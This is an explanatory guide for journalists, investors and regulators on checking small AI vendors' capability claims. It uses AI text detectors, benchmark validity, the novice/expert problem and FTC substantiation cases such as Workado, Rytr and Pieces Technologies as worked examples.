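# How journalists, investors and regulators can vet capability claims from small AI vendors

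## What is a capability claim, and why is a small vendor's hard to check?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI product can do a given task, or do it at a given level. Vendors, the companies that make or sell these products, make such claims in advertisements, investor pitches, tenders and interviews. Investors buy shares, school districts sign contracts and reporters write stories based on these claims. Few of these people could examine the product as an engineer would, but they can find out exactly what the vendor has claimed and then ask whether the evidence supports it.

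In October 2023 an Arizona company now called Workado advertised "98% accuracy" for a text detector, software that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a passage. The advertisement is an exhibit to *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a 2025 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. A complete capability claim has six parts, and the advertisement supplied only some of them.

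| Part | Question | What the advertisement gave |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What does the product do? | Tells whether text is human or AI-generated |
| Material | On what? | "Your text" |
| Conditions | In what circumstances? | Four AI sources, among them ChatGPT and Claude; nothing on length, editing or disguise |
| Comparator | Better than what? | "A generic AI detector", unnamed |
| Measure | What does the figure count? | "Accuracy" |
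| Number | How much, out of how many tries? | 98 or 98.3 percent; no number of tries |

A claim to detect "AI-generated" text is unclear unless the vendor says what the term covers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published research abstracts and three AI rewrites of each, ranging from a polished version of the existing abstract to a new one drafted from the article. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the polished abstracts as AI, depending on the period, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Those flags are correct if the task is to find text that an AI has reworded, but they may be false accusations if the task is to find authors who did not do their own work. A vendor that doesn't specify the task can count them as successes in either case.

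The kind of text matters as much. Among unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1 percent in chemistry and 26.6 percent in theology. Some of these abstracts may have been written with AI, so the flags are not necessarily mistakes, but a single figure for all text would be a poor guide in either field.

A detector that does well under one set of conditions can do much worse under another. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on passages that AI models had written from a prompt of a few words. The detectors missed 1 percent or fewer, but they missed between 10 and 18 percent when the models imitated a particular author's style. Results also vary for "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that Pangram held up well against one such tool, StealthGPT.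 A year later Karr and colleagues found that more than 96 percent of AI rewrites got past both their detectors after being run through another, Undetectable AI. Both findings can be right, because the tools, the texts and the versions differ. A vendor's claim that its detector resists humanizers is therefore compatible with either finding if it gives no tool and no date.

Whether a number is impressive depends on the comparator, which is whatever the vendor measures the product against. In Jabarian and Imas's test, a free open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre, while the three commercial products all stayed under 3 percent. An accuracy of 98 percent would be impressive next to the open-source detector but ordinary next to the commercial ones.

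Accuracy is the share of passages that the detector sorts correctly. It combines two errors that harm very different people: flagging human writing as AI and letting AI writing through. The percentage also doesn't show how many passages were tested, since 59 right answers out of 60 make 98.3 percent, and so do 9,830 out of 10,000.

A claim with a missing part is very hard to refute, though it may still be true. Suppose an outsider tries the detector on restaurant reviews and gets 80 percent. The vendor can answer that reviews are too short, that somebody had edited them, or that the figure referred to a different cutoff score. Any of these answers might be honest, but a buyer learns nothing from a claim that no result could contradict. Jabarian and Imas find published detector figures hard to verify for much the same reasons, because vendors often rely on private data and report a single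 cutoff.

### Using AI and performing well

The detector claim concerns performance. Vendors also make a more basic claim, that the product uses AI at all. AI washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", covers exaggeration of both kinds: overstating how much AI a product uses, or how well that AI works. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, separates them in a typology. Under "fictitious AI claims" Elsayed puts a company that relabels a fixed set of rules as AI-powered. Under overstated autonomy or capability comes a service that relies on human staff while its seller advertises it as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy". (The typology sorts practices. It does not measure how common they are.)

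The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Whether a product uses AI depends on how the company makes it, so the evidence is in the code, the supplier contracts and the payroll. An accuracy test will not settle it, because hidden human workers may score very well. Elsayed's second example could be 99 percent accurate and still be a deception, because people did the work. Conversely, Workado's detector did run on a real AI model, but that did not show how often it was right.

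Customers' disapproval looks like a weak check on either kind. *AI-washing* (2025), which uses the term more widely to include companies that hide their use of AI, compared how consumers react to hiding AI and to overstating it. Hiding it brought harsher moral judgments, but overstating it had no such effect. The researchers suggest this may be because people have come to expect overstatement.

### Matching the test to the claim

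Once the parts of a claim are clear, the next step is to check it against the evidence. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reduces this to three questions: what exactly does the company claim, what did it test, and what makes the test result a reason to believe the claim?

Some capability claims concern a criterion, something one can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. Others concern a construct, something abstract, such as intelligence or reasoning, that one can only infer from measurements. A good arithmetic score is strong evidence that a system can serve as a calculator but weak evidence that it is intelligent.

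Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get about 65 percent right. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The claim that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, such as tests in other fields and tests with open-ended answers. The claim that it reasons at graduate level in general is largely unsupported. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, makes the same point from the reader's side. A GPQA score of 87 percent may lead one person to wonder whether the model can write a research paper and another to wonder whether it can help with high-school homework,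 and each conclusion requires a different inference from the score.

To judge that step, the brief uses a concept from educational testing called validity, which is how well evidence supports the way people interpret a score. It names five types of validity.

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases? A detector test that contains only untouched human essays and complete AI drafts leaves out the essay that a student wrote and an AI polished.
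- Criterion validity: do the scores agree with a standard that people already have reason to trust? GPQA scores would mean more if they rose and fell with results on real graduate examinations.
- Construct validity: does the test measure the thing it is supposed to measure? A multiple-choice paper can reward good test-taking strategy, which is not the same as reasoning.
- External validity: does the result hold in other settings? Epoch AI's detectors did nearly perfectly on plainly prompted AI text and much worse on imitations of a real author.
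- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the score? A university that disciplined students on a detector's verdict alone might punish theologians far more often than chemists.

These questions can be hard to answer. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring of GPQA subjective, and a layperson could hardly have produced it, because it requires knowing what multiple-choice formats miss. GPQA is also public, so anyone can look up what it contains, but buyers often can't do the same for a small company's tests, which may not be published.

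### Why small vendors are a special case

Large AI developers overclaim too, and the HAI brief opens with examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. But thousands of outsiders try those companies' products, and some publish their findings. Smaller vendors get much less attention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. To qualify, a product needed heavy public interest, a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer on one of several lists of major AI companies. The index also excluded tools for a single field, such as legal analysis, so a small firm with one specialised product would usually be excluded on both grounds. The index reviewed documents and demonstrations but did not test performance. Even for these prominent products, the researchers found no public information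 for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments.

Some vendors also make their claims harder to check by forbidding customers, in their terms of service, to publish test results. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such terms, quotes a clause from Luma AI that bars users from publishing "benchmarks or performance information" and, by its own count, has found similar provisions on 281 platforms. Larger companies do this too, but the restriction probably has more effect at small ones, because a vendor with forty customers can expect to know which of them disclosed results.

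A young company's method may be its only asset, so it has a legitimate reason not to show its data or model, and an outsider cannot tell that reason from a bad one. The company also has a short track record. A single headline figure matters more to a startup because it may decide whether the next round of funding happens, whereas a large firm can survive the failure of one product's figure. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that investors already act on doubtful readings of benchmark results.

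None of this is evidence that a small vendor's claim is false. Pangram has a staff of about 25, according to the forum post *one pager brief on pangram labs*, and its central claim has held up in outside tests. Jabarian and Imas ran it on 1,992 human passages from six genres, with AI counterparts from four models, and found error rates close to zero. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram could wrongly flag 0.5 percent or less of the human text without losing its ability to catch AI text. They had tuned each detector's cutoff to their own test texts, which makes all of them look better. But Epoch AI later used the default settings and found that Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages. It also missed a quarter of the AI-written scientific passages that imitated a real author, so the claim holds under some conditions and not others.

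Readers should therefore be less certain about a small vendor's claims, without leaning towards disbelief. Distrusting every small vendor does harm, as does believing them all. Chris Mufarrige, who directed consumer protection at the FTC when it announced the Workado settlement, argued that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers.

### How a novice can judge an expert

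Philosophers have long discussed this problem. In Plato, Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes a novice who hears two putative experts disagree, has no opinion on the subject worth relying on, and must decide whom to believe. Much of what the experts say is esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might still use. It is worth asking how easily a vendor could manufacture each kind.

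The first is argument. A novice who cannot follow the technical points may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of expertise, but warns that coaching can produce quickness and polish. A sales meeting gives the novice less evidence than the debate he describes, because usually only one side is present.

The second is agreement from other experts, and here Goldman has a small proof. Call the claim H, and suppose that an expert X is three times as likely to endorse H if it is true as if it is false. Hearing X's endorsement should then multiply the novice's odds on H by three. Now a second person, Y, endorses it as well. The odds grow by a further factor:

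P(Y endorses, given that X did and H is true) / P(Y endorses, given that X did and H is false)

If Y merely repeats X, Y is as likely to do so when H is false as when it is true, so the fraction equals 1 and the novice learns nothing new. Starting from even odds, one endorsement from X brings the novice to 3 to 1, and nine repetitions of it don't change those odds. A second, independent tester as discerning as X would bring them to 9 to 1 by reaching the same verdict. A vendor can easily produce repetitions by giving the same figure to partners, resellers and trade newsletters.

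David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some merit. People sometimes choose carefully whom to follow, and a hospital that adopts a vendor's figure after questioning the engineers has added information even if it ran no test. But the novice has to know that the hospital asked questions, which a logo on a customer page does not show.

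Goldman's third source is the appraisal of experts by other experts, which includes degrees and other credentials. A vendor cannot easily fake a doctorate from a known university, but it can hire someone who has one or pay for an award. A credential is also evidence of a person's competence, and only indirect evidence that the product works.

The fourth source of evidence is interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Every vendor has an interest in its own claim, so this source does little to separate one vendor from another. It is more useful for judging the people who vouch for vendors. A vendor cannot make those people disinterested, though it can hide a payment to them.

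Goldman thinks the fifth source, the track record, is perhaps the best. Only an astronomer can predict today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain date, but anybody in Santa Fe can check the prediction when the day comes. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something. A vendor can still report only its successes, but it cannot easily fake a full record of predictions that others wrote down beforehand. Unfortunately, this is the source a young company is most likely to lack.

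Goldman's list is about judging the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) treats the alternative, assessing the issue oneself, as extremely unpromising because experts have the advantage of their training. Assessing an AI product oneself is less hopeless than assessing a scientific theory. A head teacher who could never assess a detector's design can test it on fifty essays whose authors she knows. But she cannot learn how accurate it is from ordinary use, since nobody later tells her who wrote each essay. To be sure their human passages were written by people, Jabarian and Imas took them all from before 2020.

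## What evidence does the law require behind a claim?

US advertising law gives some help to the head teacher with her fifty essays, because it requires a company to have evidence for any objective claim before advertising it. Lawyers call that evidence substantiation. The requirement is decades older than the AI industry, and it applies to a startup with ten employees as much as to a drug company.

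### From Section 5 to a "reasonable basis"

The rule rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, set out the courts' test for deception in a dissent (Ferguson 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The company must have represented or left out something in a way likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and the point must be material, meaning that it would matter to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement actually fooled anyone.

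That test does not mention evidence. The FTC added an evidence requirement in a 1972 decision on Pfizer's advertising. According to the law review article *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the FTC warned that an advertiser without a "reasonable basis" for a claim breaks the law even if the claim is true.

Under a 1984 FTC policy statement that still governs, an objective claim implies that the advertiser has good grounds for making it. Buyers would rely less on "removes 99 percent of stains" if they knew that nobody had tried the product on a stain. A company with no grounds for its claim has therefore misled buyers about something material, its own evidence.

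The FTC can challenge an AI claim as false, which requires someone to test the product, or as unsubstantiated, which depends on what evidence the company had when it published the claim. A vendor that never ran a test can lose on the second ground even if its claim is true.

The duty also covers implied claims. A vendor that calls its chatbot a "robot lawyer", as DoNotPay did, needs evidence for whatever a reasonable reader takes that to mean. The FTC has committed to challenging claims only on reasonable readings. A slogan such as "you'll love it" needs no evidence because it makes no objective claim.

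### How much evidence is enough

The 1984 statement lists six factors rather than setting a sample size or pass mark. The table applies them to two hypothetical products, an app that identifies garden birds from photographs and software that looks for strokes on brain scans.

| Factor | Bird app: "right nine times in ten" | Scan software: "finds 95 percent of strokes" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific figure, which users can partly check with a field guide | A specific figure, which patients cannot check at all |
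| Product | A cheap hobby app | A tool that doctors consult in emergencies |
| Consequences of a false claim | A wrong entry in a notebook | Missed strokes, disability, deaths |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | Some pleasure | Faster treatment |
| Cost of getting the evidence | Low: a birdwatcher labels a few hundred photographs | High: scans whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed by other means |
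| What experts in the field consider reasonable | Ordinary garden photographs that the app has not seen | Scans from several hospitals, none of them used in training, with false alarms counted as well |

The factors can conflict. Grave consequences raise the requirement, while the cost of testing and the benefits of a truthful claim lower it, since demanding perfect evidence would also stop honest companies from making claims. For the scan software, the harm from a false figure is so large that expense could hardly excuse a weak test. The bird app needs much less evidence, but testing it is so cheap that its maker has no excuse for skipping it. Many AI products are similarly cheap to test, because anyone with a few hundred labelled examples can run them through the software in an afternoon.

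FTC orders usually state the reasonable basis requirement as "competent and reliable evidence", meaning evidence that is sufficient in quality and quantity by the standards of experts in the field. Experts in a young field may not have settled standards, which leaves room for dispute. The FTC uses expert testimony and consumer surveys to decide what buyers expect and whether the company's evidence meets that expectation.

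### When the advertisement mentions tests

The six factors apply when a company advertises a claim without mentioning evidence. If the company uses a phrase like "tests prove" or "studies show", it must have at least the support it advertised. A company that advertises its bird app as "proven in tests" needs tests, even though a careful hobbyist's records might otherwise have been enough.

An advertisement can also imply a test without mentioning one, and the company must then have the amount and type of evidence that the advertisement implies. Readers will arguably assume that a specific figure, such as the 98 percent in Workado's advertisement, came from a test. A demonstration can also imply evidence. Preston's *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions* treats demonstrated proof and cited proof as separate kinds of misrepresentation, so a staged video can misrepresent evidence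 even if nobody in it mentions a study.

### Evidence that arrives late

A company sometimes tests its product only after a regulator contacts it. The FTC may consider such evidence for limited purposes: to decide whether to bring a case, whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered, and how broad an order should be. If the late evidence shows that the claim was true, the agency will often drop the matter. But it doesn't have to, and the later evidence doesn't undo the violation.

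Evidence for claims about AI products can go out of date quickly, since vendors replace the underlying model every few months. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a law firm's overview, Fleischaker (2026) advises companies to back claims about what a product does now with current evidence. By that reasoning, a test of last year's model is weak support for a current advertisement.

A vendor must hold evidence for its claims but does not have to publish it. The FTC requests files through nonpublic letters or formal demands, and it rarely announces an investigation before it ends. Customers therefore cannot look up a vendor's evidence, but they can ask for it, and a vendor that has obeyed the law already has something to send.

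### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, announced five actions as Operation AI Comply. It had brought similar cases before, including one against CRI Genetics over the accuracy of its DNA reports. The sweep made AI marketing a declared priority, and the agency kept that priority when the administration changed. Most of the main cases since mid-2024 fall into two groups, though a few don't fit neatly into either.

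| Company | FTC action | What the company promised | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | 2024 | A "7-figure business" selling online | Money-making |
| Ascend Ecom | 2024 | Five-figure monthly income from online stores | Money-making |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | 2024 | $10,000 a month from online stores | Money-making |
| DoNotPay | 2024 | A substitute for a human lawyer | Performance |
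| Rytr | 2024 | No disputed promise; its tool drafted reviews | Neither |
| Evolv | 2024 | Better weapons screening | Performance |
| IntelliVision | 2024 | Face recognition without racial or gender bias | Performance |
| accessiBe | 2025 | Websites that disabled people can use | Performance |
| Click Profit | 2025 | Thousands of dollars a month in passive income | Money-making |
| Workado | 2025 | 98 percent accurate text detection | Performance |
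| Air AI | 2025 | Business income, and software that replaces staff | Both |
| Growth Cave | Settled 2026 | A business opportunity and credit repair | Money-making |
| Cox Media Group | 2026 | "Active Listening" for targeting advertisements | Performance |

In the money-making cases, the disputed claim is about income, and the AI is mostly incidental. Ascend Ecom's operators allegedly took at least $25 million from customers who paid tens of thousands of dollars each for online stores. After its customers sued, Passive Scaling returned as FBA Machine, with "AI-powered" pricing tools. The evidence in such cases is customer accounts, which anyone can read. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) reports that a fifth of Click Profit's customers earned nothing after hosting fees and another third earned under $2,500, which could be established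 without examining an algorithm.

A performance case needs evidence about the software itself. The two kinds of case are easy to confuse, and the same Benesch overview wrongly describes Workado, which sold a text detector, as promising passive income. About half the companies in the table faced no complaint about how well their AI worked, so a count of "AI-washing cases" is a poor measure of how often the FTC has examined an AI product.

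The FTC (2025) alleged in federal court that Air AI deceived small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds, and that some lost as much as $250,000. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) notes that the complaint also challenged a claim about the product itself, that it could work autonomously and let buyers avoid hiring people. Growth Cave is a simpler case because the FTC's charges, as Everything-PR describes them, concerned a business opportunity and credit repair scheme, although DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) treats it as part of the same campaign.

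In the FTC's AI cases, the customers have often been other companies. DLA Piper (2026) counted Cox Media as the thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024 and found that seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to businesses. (Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the total depends heavily on what one includes.) The same standards of deception and substantiation apply to a sales pitch to a company's purchasing department as to a consumer advertisement. They therefore cover most of what small AI vendors say, because these vendors tend to sell to firms, clinics and schools.

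### Liability for other people's sales material

Under a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities," the FTC can hold a vendor responsible for deceiving customers it never speaks to. The doctrine covers anyone who gives others the means to deceive the public, such as a vendor that writes a deceptive brochure and answers to likely questions, then leaves the selling to a reseller who believes them.

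Ferguson traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* The company sold clothing falsely labeled as wool and argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers knew the truth. The Court held it responsible anyway, since it had supplied the labels that the retailers used to mislead shoppers. Later cases extended the idea to promoters at the top of pyramid schemes who give recruits false earnings statements to repeat.

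According to Fleischaker, the FTC has revived the doctrine in several recent AI actions, charging suppliers of marketing materials, sales pitches and scripted answers alongside the companies that used them. A buyer reading a reseller's claim may therefore be reading the vendor's own text.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

The FTC also used the doctrine against Rytr, a small company with an AI writing assistant, in what became the most disputed of the original five cases. One of Rytr's 43 writing functions drafted customer reviews from a few keywords. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if posted. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 drafts. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any review-writing service.

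The vote was 3 to 2. Ferguson objected that Rytr itself had made no misleading statement and that the complaint did not identify any published review written with Rytr. In his view, supplying a tool with both honest and dishonest uses could be unlawful only if the supplier knew or had reason to know that a customer would use it to deceive. Otherwise, he argued, the FTC could pursue the makers of pencils and printers. Holyoak argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that the majority had ignored the benefits of a first draft. For example, a draft review of dog shampoo that mentions shedding might remind the owner that the dog has been shedding more. She also noted that the complaint did not give the period over which subscribers had generated their thousands of drafts.

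By December 2025 the FTC had adopted the dissenters' view. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision to set aside the Rytr order as the first result. Ferguson and Mark Meador, then the only members of the five-seat commission, made that decision. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that both were Republicans.

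The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the two commissioners' reasons for setting aside the order against Rytr. First, they wrote that the complaint had never described a violation. Courts apply the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine when a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, when its product is inherently deceptive, or when it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found none of these in the allegations, nor the substantial injury that an unfair practice requires. Second, they concluded that an order that corrected no violation could not benefit consumers and only burdened innovation.

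The Consumer Federation of America had defended the original order, and in its *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, its director of AI and privacy, Ben Winters, called the reversal "a green light for scammers". That overstates the legal effect, because publishing fake reviews remains illegal. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) reports that the FTC sent companies letters about its 2024 rule against such reviews, and interprets this as a shift in enforcement from the tool to the people who misuse it. Still, the critics have a practical point. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate 10,000 reviews, and a regulator can stop one supplier more easily than it can find each person who posts them.

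The reversal barely changes the law on capability claims, because nobody accused Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. Ferguson and Holyoak voted for the DoNotPay complaint on the same day they opposed the Rytr complaint, and the 2025 order cites DoNotPay as the kind of case the agency will continue to bring.

### The FTC since the summer of 2026

On 27 August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized its orders against Cox Media and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 in total. Later announcements need more careful reading. In October the agency began sending refunds to Cleo AI customers (*FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers*, 2026). The company does use an AI classifier to set the size of its cash advances, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, but the FTC's case was about how much money customers could get and how soon.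 That month the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* described an inquiry into leading AI developers. The inquiry has not yet led to any allegations, and it concerns the largest companies.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed stretching the idea of an implied claim much further. It suggested that AI developers probably deceive users if they steer a model's answers towards aims that users don't expect. It reasoned that a company which markets its model as helpful leads people to expect the most accurate answer available. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that government may not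 make itself the arbiter of truth. The objections are strong, because "helpful" is far from the kind of objective claim that the 1984 statement addressed.

### Other bodies

US states have their own consumer protection laws. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over its accuracy claims. State of AI, an anonymous online wiki, reports that the settlement carried no fine but required five years of monitoring and disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices what companies tell investors.

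The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. The division has objected to AI advertisements that present unreleased features as available, to demonstrations that imply a performance the product can't sustain, and to productivity claims that rest on users' impressions. According to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, the division can only recommend changes, not award money, and most of its cases begin with a competitor's challenge. It may therefore never review a small vendor that competitors don't see as a threat. A favourable decision doesn't protect a company from the FTC, since the 1984 statement reserves the agency's right to make its own judgment.

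Britain's advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, similarly requires marketers to hold documentary proof of objective claims before they publish them.

### What a settlement establishes

Most of these cases end in a consent order, in which the company accepts restrictions and usually admits nothing. National Law Review notes that Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and Everything-PR reports the same of Evolv. No judge weighed the evidence in the Rytr complaint. Judges did freeze the three online-store schemes of 2024 and appoint receivers, but these were temporary measures before any trial.

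Both sides have reasons to settle that are unrelated to who is right. A small company may be unable to pay for a lawsuit, and settling saves the FTC time. DLA Piper explains that to get money from Cox Media without a settlement, the agency would have needed a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then a second case in federal court. Holyoak warned that, without a court to review them, the agency can advance theories that a judge would probably reject, and that other companies then change their behaviour to fit them. Fifteen months after the Rytr complaint, the agency decided that the facts it had alleged did not amount to a violation.

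The sum announced in a settlement can also be far more than the company has to pay. Air AI's settlement included an $18 million judgment, but according to AI Law Wiki's *FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* (2026), the operators had to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. A reporter can accurately write that the FTC alleged a claim was false and that the company agreed to stop making it. To write that the claim was false, the reporter needs evidence such as a test result or the company's own records.

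## What does an accuracy figure prove?

In Workado's case a test result does exist, and it was online while the company was advertising. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's detector used an unmodified copy of a free AI model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis, and the company based the 98.3 percent figure on the students' own tests.

The students, Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, wanted to detect machine-written text in academic work. They trained the model on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by researchers and half by ChatGPT, and tested it on abstracts not used in training. They list its accuracy as 98.2 percent on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Workado's figure was a tenth of a point higher, a negligible difference.

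The complaint does not criticize the students' work. Their result shows how often the model correctly told human-written research abstracts from ones written by ChatGPT. But Workado sold its detector mainly for marketing copy and advertised that it also worked on text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4. It also advertised training on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, although the students had used only abstracts. The Hugging Face page offers related models trained on Wikipedia introductions, but Workado chose one with "academic" in its name. A customer who learned which model the detector used could have spotted the problem without reading any code.

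Workado advertised one type of error as a strength. It claimed its detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic." A vendor that counts wrongly flagged human text as a success will not report it as an error.

### What the 53 percent measures

The students also tested the model on non-academic text. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written passages was 74.5 percent, and it identified 53.2 percent of the AI-written ones. The FTC's press release announcing the case incorrectly gave 53 percent as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and Mufarrige said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The release also credited "independent testing", but the testers had developed the model themselves and were independent only of Workado. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, correctly reported the 53 percent figure as the share of AI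 text that the model identified.

The two measures give very different impressions of the model. If both results come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages, the model must have passed about 96 percent of the human passages, because 74.5 is the average of 53 and 96. A coin toss would pass half of them. So the model rarely accused a human writer, but it missed nearly half of the AI text. The complaint compares it to a coin toss for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector would flag AI-written copy. A reporter who writes that the detector was "53 percent accurate" repeats Workado's mistake, because that figure covers only the AI text.

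### Results that don't transfer

Workado's advertising shows a general fault, in which a vendor measures a product on one kind of material, or borrows somebody else's measurement, and uses the figure to sell it for another kind. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* shows how much this can matter for detectors. It tested RoBERTa, the language model that Sivesind and Winje had adapted. On several benchmarks, RoBERTa matched or beat the specialised detectors built around those benchmarks, but its performance fell sharply when the topic or the AI system producing the text changed, and Workado had changed both.

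A vendor's performance figure may not hold up in an outside study, even when the vendor is large. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, gives an example in its comments on the Workado case (EPIC, 2025). Epic, a large health records company unrelated to the group, marketed an algorithm for predicting sepsis with a score of 76 to 83 percent. A later study of 27,000 patients put the score at about 63 percent and found that the algorithm had missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. EPIC calls both scores "accuracy", but they measure how well the algorithm ranks patients by risk, not how many it sorts correctly.

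A reader without technical training can look for this fault by writing down what the test contained and what the product will handle in use. For Workado, the two descriptions would be "abstracts of research papers, half by ChatGPT" and "advertising copy, by any AI system". The same comparison works for face recognition like IntelliVision's, which can have different error rates for different groups of people.

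### What Workado had to do

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 runs for 20 years and covers any Workado product that detects AI-generated content, including images. The company may not advertise how well such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence, the standard described above, when it makes the claim. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must report to the FTC on its compliance. Workado paid no money and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but each violation of the order can cost it up to $53,088.

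The most useful part for outsiders is the list of records that Workado must keep for any test it relies on. They include:

- the test data, where they came from, and how many items of each kind they contained;
- the steps that kept the test data separate from the training data;
- the reasons why the test data suit the way customers will use the product;
- the analysis of the results, including the table of right and wrong answers for each kind of item, which statisticians call a confusion matrix.

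Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including complaints. If it had kept such a file in 2023, the third item would have exposed the problem.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a provision that also requires Workado to post a statement of its supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the order has no such provision. It was already missing from the FTC's *Decision and Order* as proposed in April 2025, and the final version contains only a stray reference to a "Public Statement" section that does not exist. The FTC left the provision out of its list of terms when it approved the order. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, interpretations from outside the agreement and the order can't change the order's terms. The analysis therefore doesn't create the duty, and Workado, like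 other vendors, may keep its evidence private.

EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted the order to go further and require independent testing of Workado's detector. The Center also wanted Workado to state on its website how well its detection tools work. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The order may be enough to stop Workado from repeating the claim, but Workado's customers still depend on the FTC to check the file.

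### One severe error in 100,000

Workado's figure came from a real test on the wrong material. Pieces Technologies advertised an error rate so low that only an enormous test could support it.

Pieces, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatments from hospital records. At least four major Texas hospitals supplied it with patient data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the AI made up. The two figures are the same, since 0.001 percent is 1 in 100,000.

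Suppose that reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe error. The true rate could still be above zero, because rare errors may not have turned up yet. If the true rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

When a tool makes no errors in *n* tests, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is the highest rate that would still give a clean result a 5 percent chance. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Epoch AI found that Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages, so the upper limit on its false-flag rate was about 0.6 percent.

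The upper limit reaches 1 in 100,000 when *n* is about 300,000, so a company could make Pieces' claim with reasonable confidence after checking that many summaries without finding a severe error. If the reviewers found one, they would need to check about 474,000. They would also have to choose the summaries at random and compare each one with the patient's record. If they overlooked half of the severe errors, they would need to check twice as many summaries. At five minutes a summary, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work for one clinician.

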